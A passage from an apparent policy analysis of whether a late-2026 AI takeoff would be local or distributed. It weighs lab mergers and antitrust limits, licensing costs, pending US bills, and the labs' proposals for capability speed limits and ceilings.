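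Public ownership wouldn't by itself reduce the number of projects. Amazon has invested in two rival labs without merging them, and a public fund could likewise own half of every lab and leave their managers alone. But if the fund used its votes to make the labs share unreleased models, they would become one project.

Nationalising a single lab wouldn't make the takeoff local as measured by compute, since even OpenAI uses far less than half of the world's total. Merging all five labs might, because their combined share could pass half by the end of 2026. The US government could also assemble a majority without merging any labs by requisitioning data centres, since most of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States.

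Mergers between labs would face an obstacle in antitrust law. When two firms merge, the Herfindahl index rises by twice the product of their shares. Using the five labs' shares of their combined compute, a merger of the two smallest, Meta's lab and SpaceX's, would add:

2 × 16.3 × 10.0 ≈ 326

Merging OpenAI with Google DeepMind would add about 1,465 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, calculated from compute shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. A merger between any two of the five labs would exceed both limits. An agency would probably use sales rather than compute and might define the market more broadly, so these figures are only a rough guide. No two of the five have merged. SpaceX absorbed xAI, which gave the lab a richer parent but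 did not remove a competitor.

Licensing could also reduce the number of developers, though less visibly. If testing, security and legal work for a licence cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a developer that earns $200 million. The effect depends on who needs a licence. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would exempt most small developers, but it would also have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

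### Ways to keep several labs, or slow the leader

Antitrust law can keep the labs separate, but it can also stop them from agreeing to slow down, because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the most useful coordination between labs would be legally difficult and would need the government's support. Exempting the labs from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow down would also remove a protection against cartels.

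Congress is considering other restraints. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
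- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a takeoff because it applies to what happens inside the lab, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At 14 points a year, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill to outlaw superintelligence.

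These main provisions would give regulators, but not rival developers, access to the labs' work. A law requiring the leading lab to license its methods would do more than any of these provisions to produce a distributed takeoff. It would also spread anything dangerous in those methods, which may be why current proposals concentrate on supervision.

### The labs' own proposals

The labs themselves began asking for limits in the autumn of 2026. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported OpenAI's appeal on 9 September in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

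That month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same kind of access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2008 that continuous monitoring might enforce binding agreements between AI projects, and embedded evaluators are a modest version of this idea.

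In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after there was proof of adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so they weren't proposing to merge the labs.

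OpenAI wants shared limits on AI capabilities so that careful labs don't fall behind. It said that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI didn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, a lab that kept its promise would still have to trust the others to keep theirs.

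OpenAI suggested using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as the measure. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, offered to work on shared measures but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks. In his view, it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still gained ability 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same proportion held at the frontier, a ceiling would reduce progress from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies so directly to the frontier, especially once labs put all their effort into whatever the ceiling doesn't cover.

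The kind of limit also affects who benefits. In November Anthropic's best model was five points ahead of OpenAI's. If both labs obeyed a speed limit of 7 points a year, OpenAI would stay five points behind, but its lag would grow from four months to nearly nine. A fixed ceiling would let OpenAI catch up. If both labs had to stop at 180, OpenAI would reach that level about four months after Anthropic.

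Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's own company was leading the race he wanted to slow. This suspicion about Amodei's motives has some basis, since a speed limit would protect Anthropic's position. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose labs were behind, also welcomed the plan.

### Are coordinated labs one project?

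Labs that accept a common limit share a decision about when to stop, but they don't pool their unreleased improvements. They are still separate projects, much as oil companies under the same quota are still separate companies. The labs would become one project if a joint board divided their compute among research programmes, or if each could use the others' unreleased models.

Yudkowsky used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", which is broader than a local takeoff and means a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A superintelligence with technology nobody else had would be a singleton, but so would a federated world government. An agreement that could bind every lab might therefore create a singleton without a local takeoff, because no single project would have outgrown the rest. Yudkowsky considered this a good outcome, and his fallback if no AI could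 pull ahead quickly was a constitutional system under majority control.

That would give one authority the final decision but leave the research distributed, so the existence of a single authority alone would not be evidence of a local takeoff.

### Events that would change the result

At the end of 2026, this test leans towards "neither local nor distributed". The June letter makes it hard to claim that no government could stop a leading lab, and no government has merged the labs, so neither condition for a local result holds. No law keeps many developers in business or gives them access to new methods, which counts against a distributed result. The present arrangement is closest to informal licensing, although it hasn't yet reserved advanced work for a few firms.

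| Event | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A government merges the five labs | Has not happened | Local, if the merged project has most of the world's compute |
| A public fund buys half of each lab | Proposed | None, unless it makes them pool research |
| Two labs merge | Has not happened | Towards "neither" |
| Developers need approval to release models | Informal for some models, with a Senate bill pending | Towards "neither" if only large firms can comply |
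| The leader must share its methods | Not among the main provisions of the three proposals | Towards distributed |
| Labs accept a fixed ceiling | Proposed, with no first limit | Away from local, because followers catch up |
| Labs accept a speed limit | Proposed by Amodei and in the SAFE AI Act | None by itself, though the leader stays ahead for longer |
| Courts reject controls on access to models | Lawyers doubt the government's power | Slightly towards local, because the leader is harder to stop |

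A merger by government order would change the conclusion more than anything else in the table, and it could come with little warning. In June the government went from a voluntary framework to a compulsory licence in ten days, through a letter it never published.
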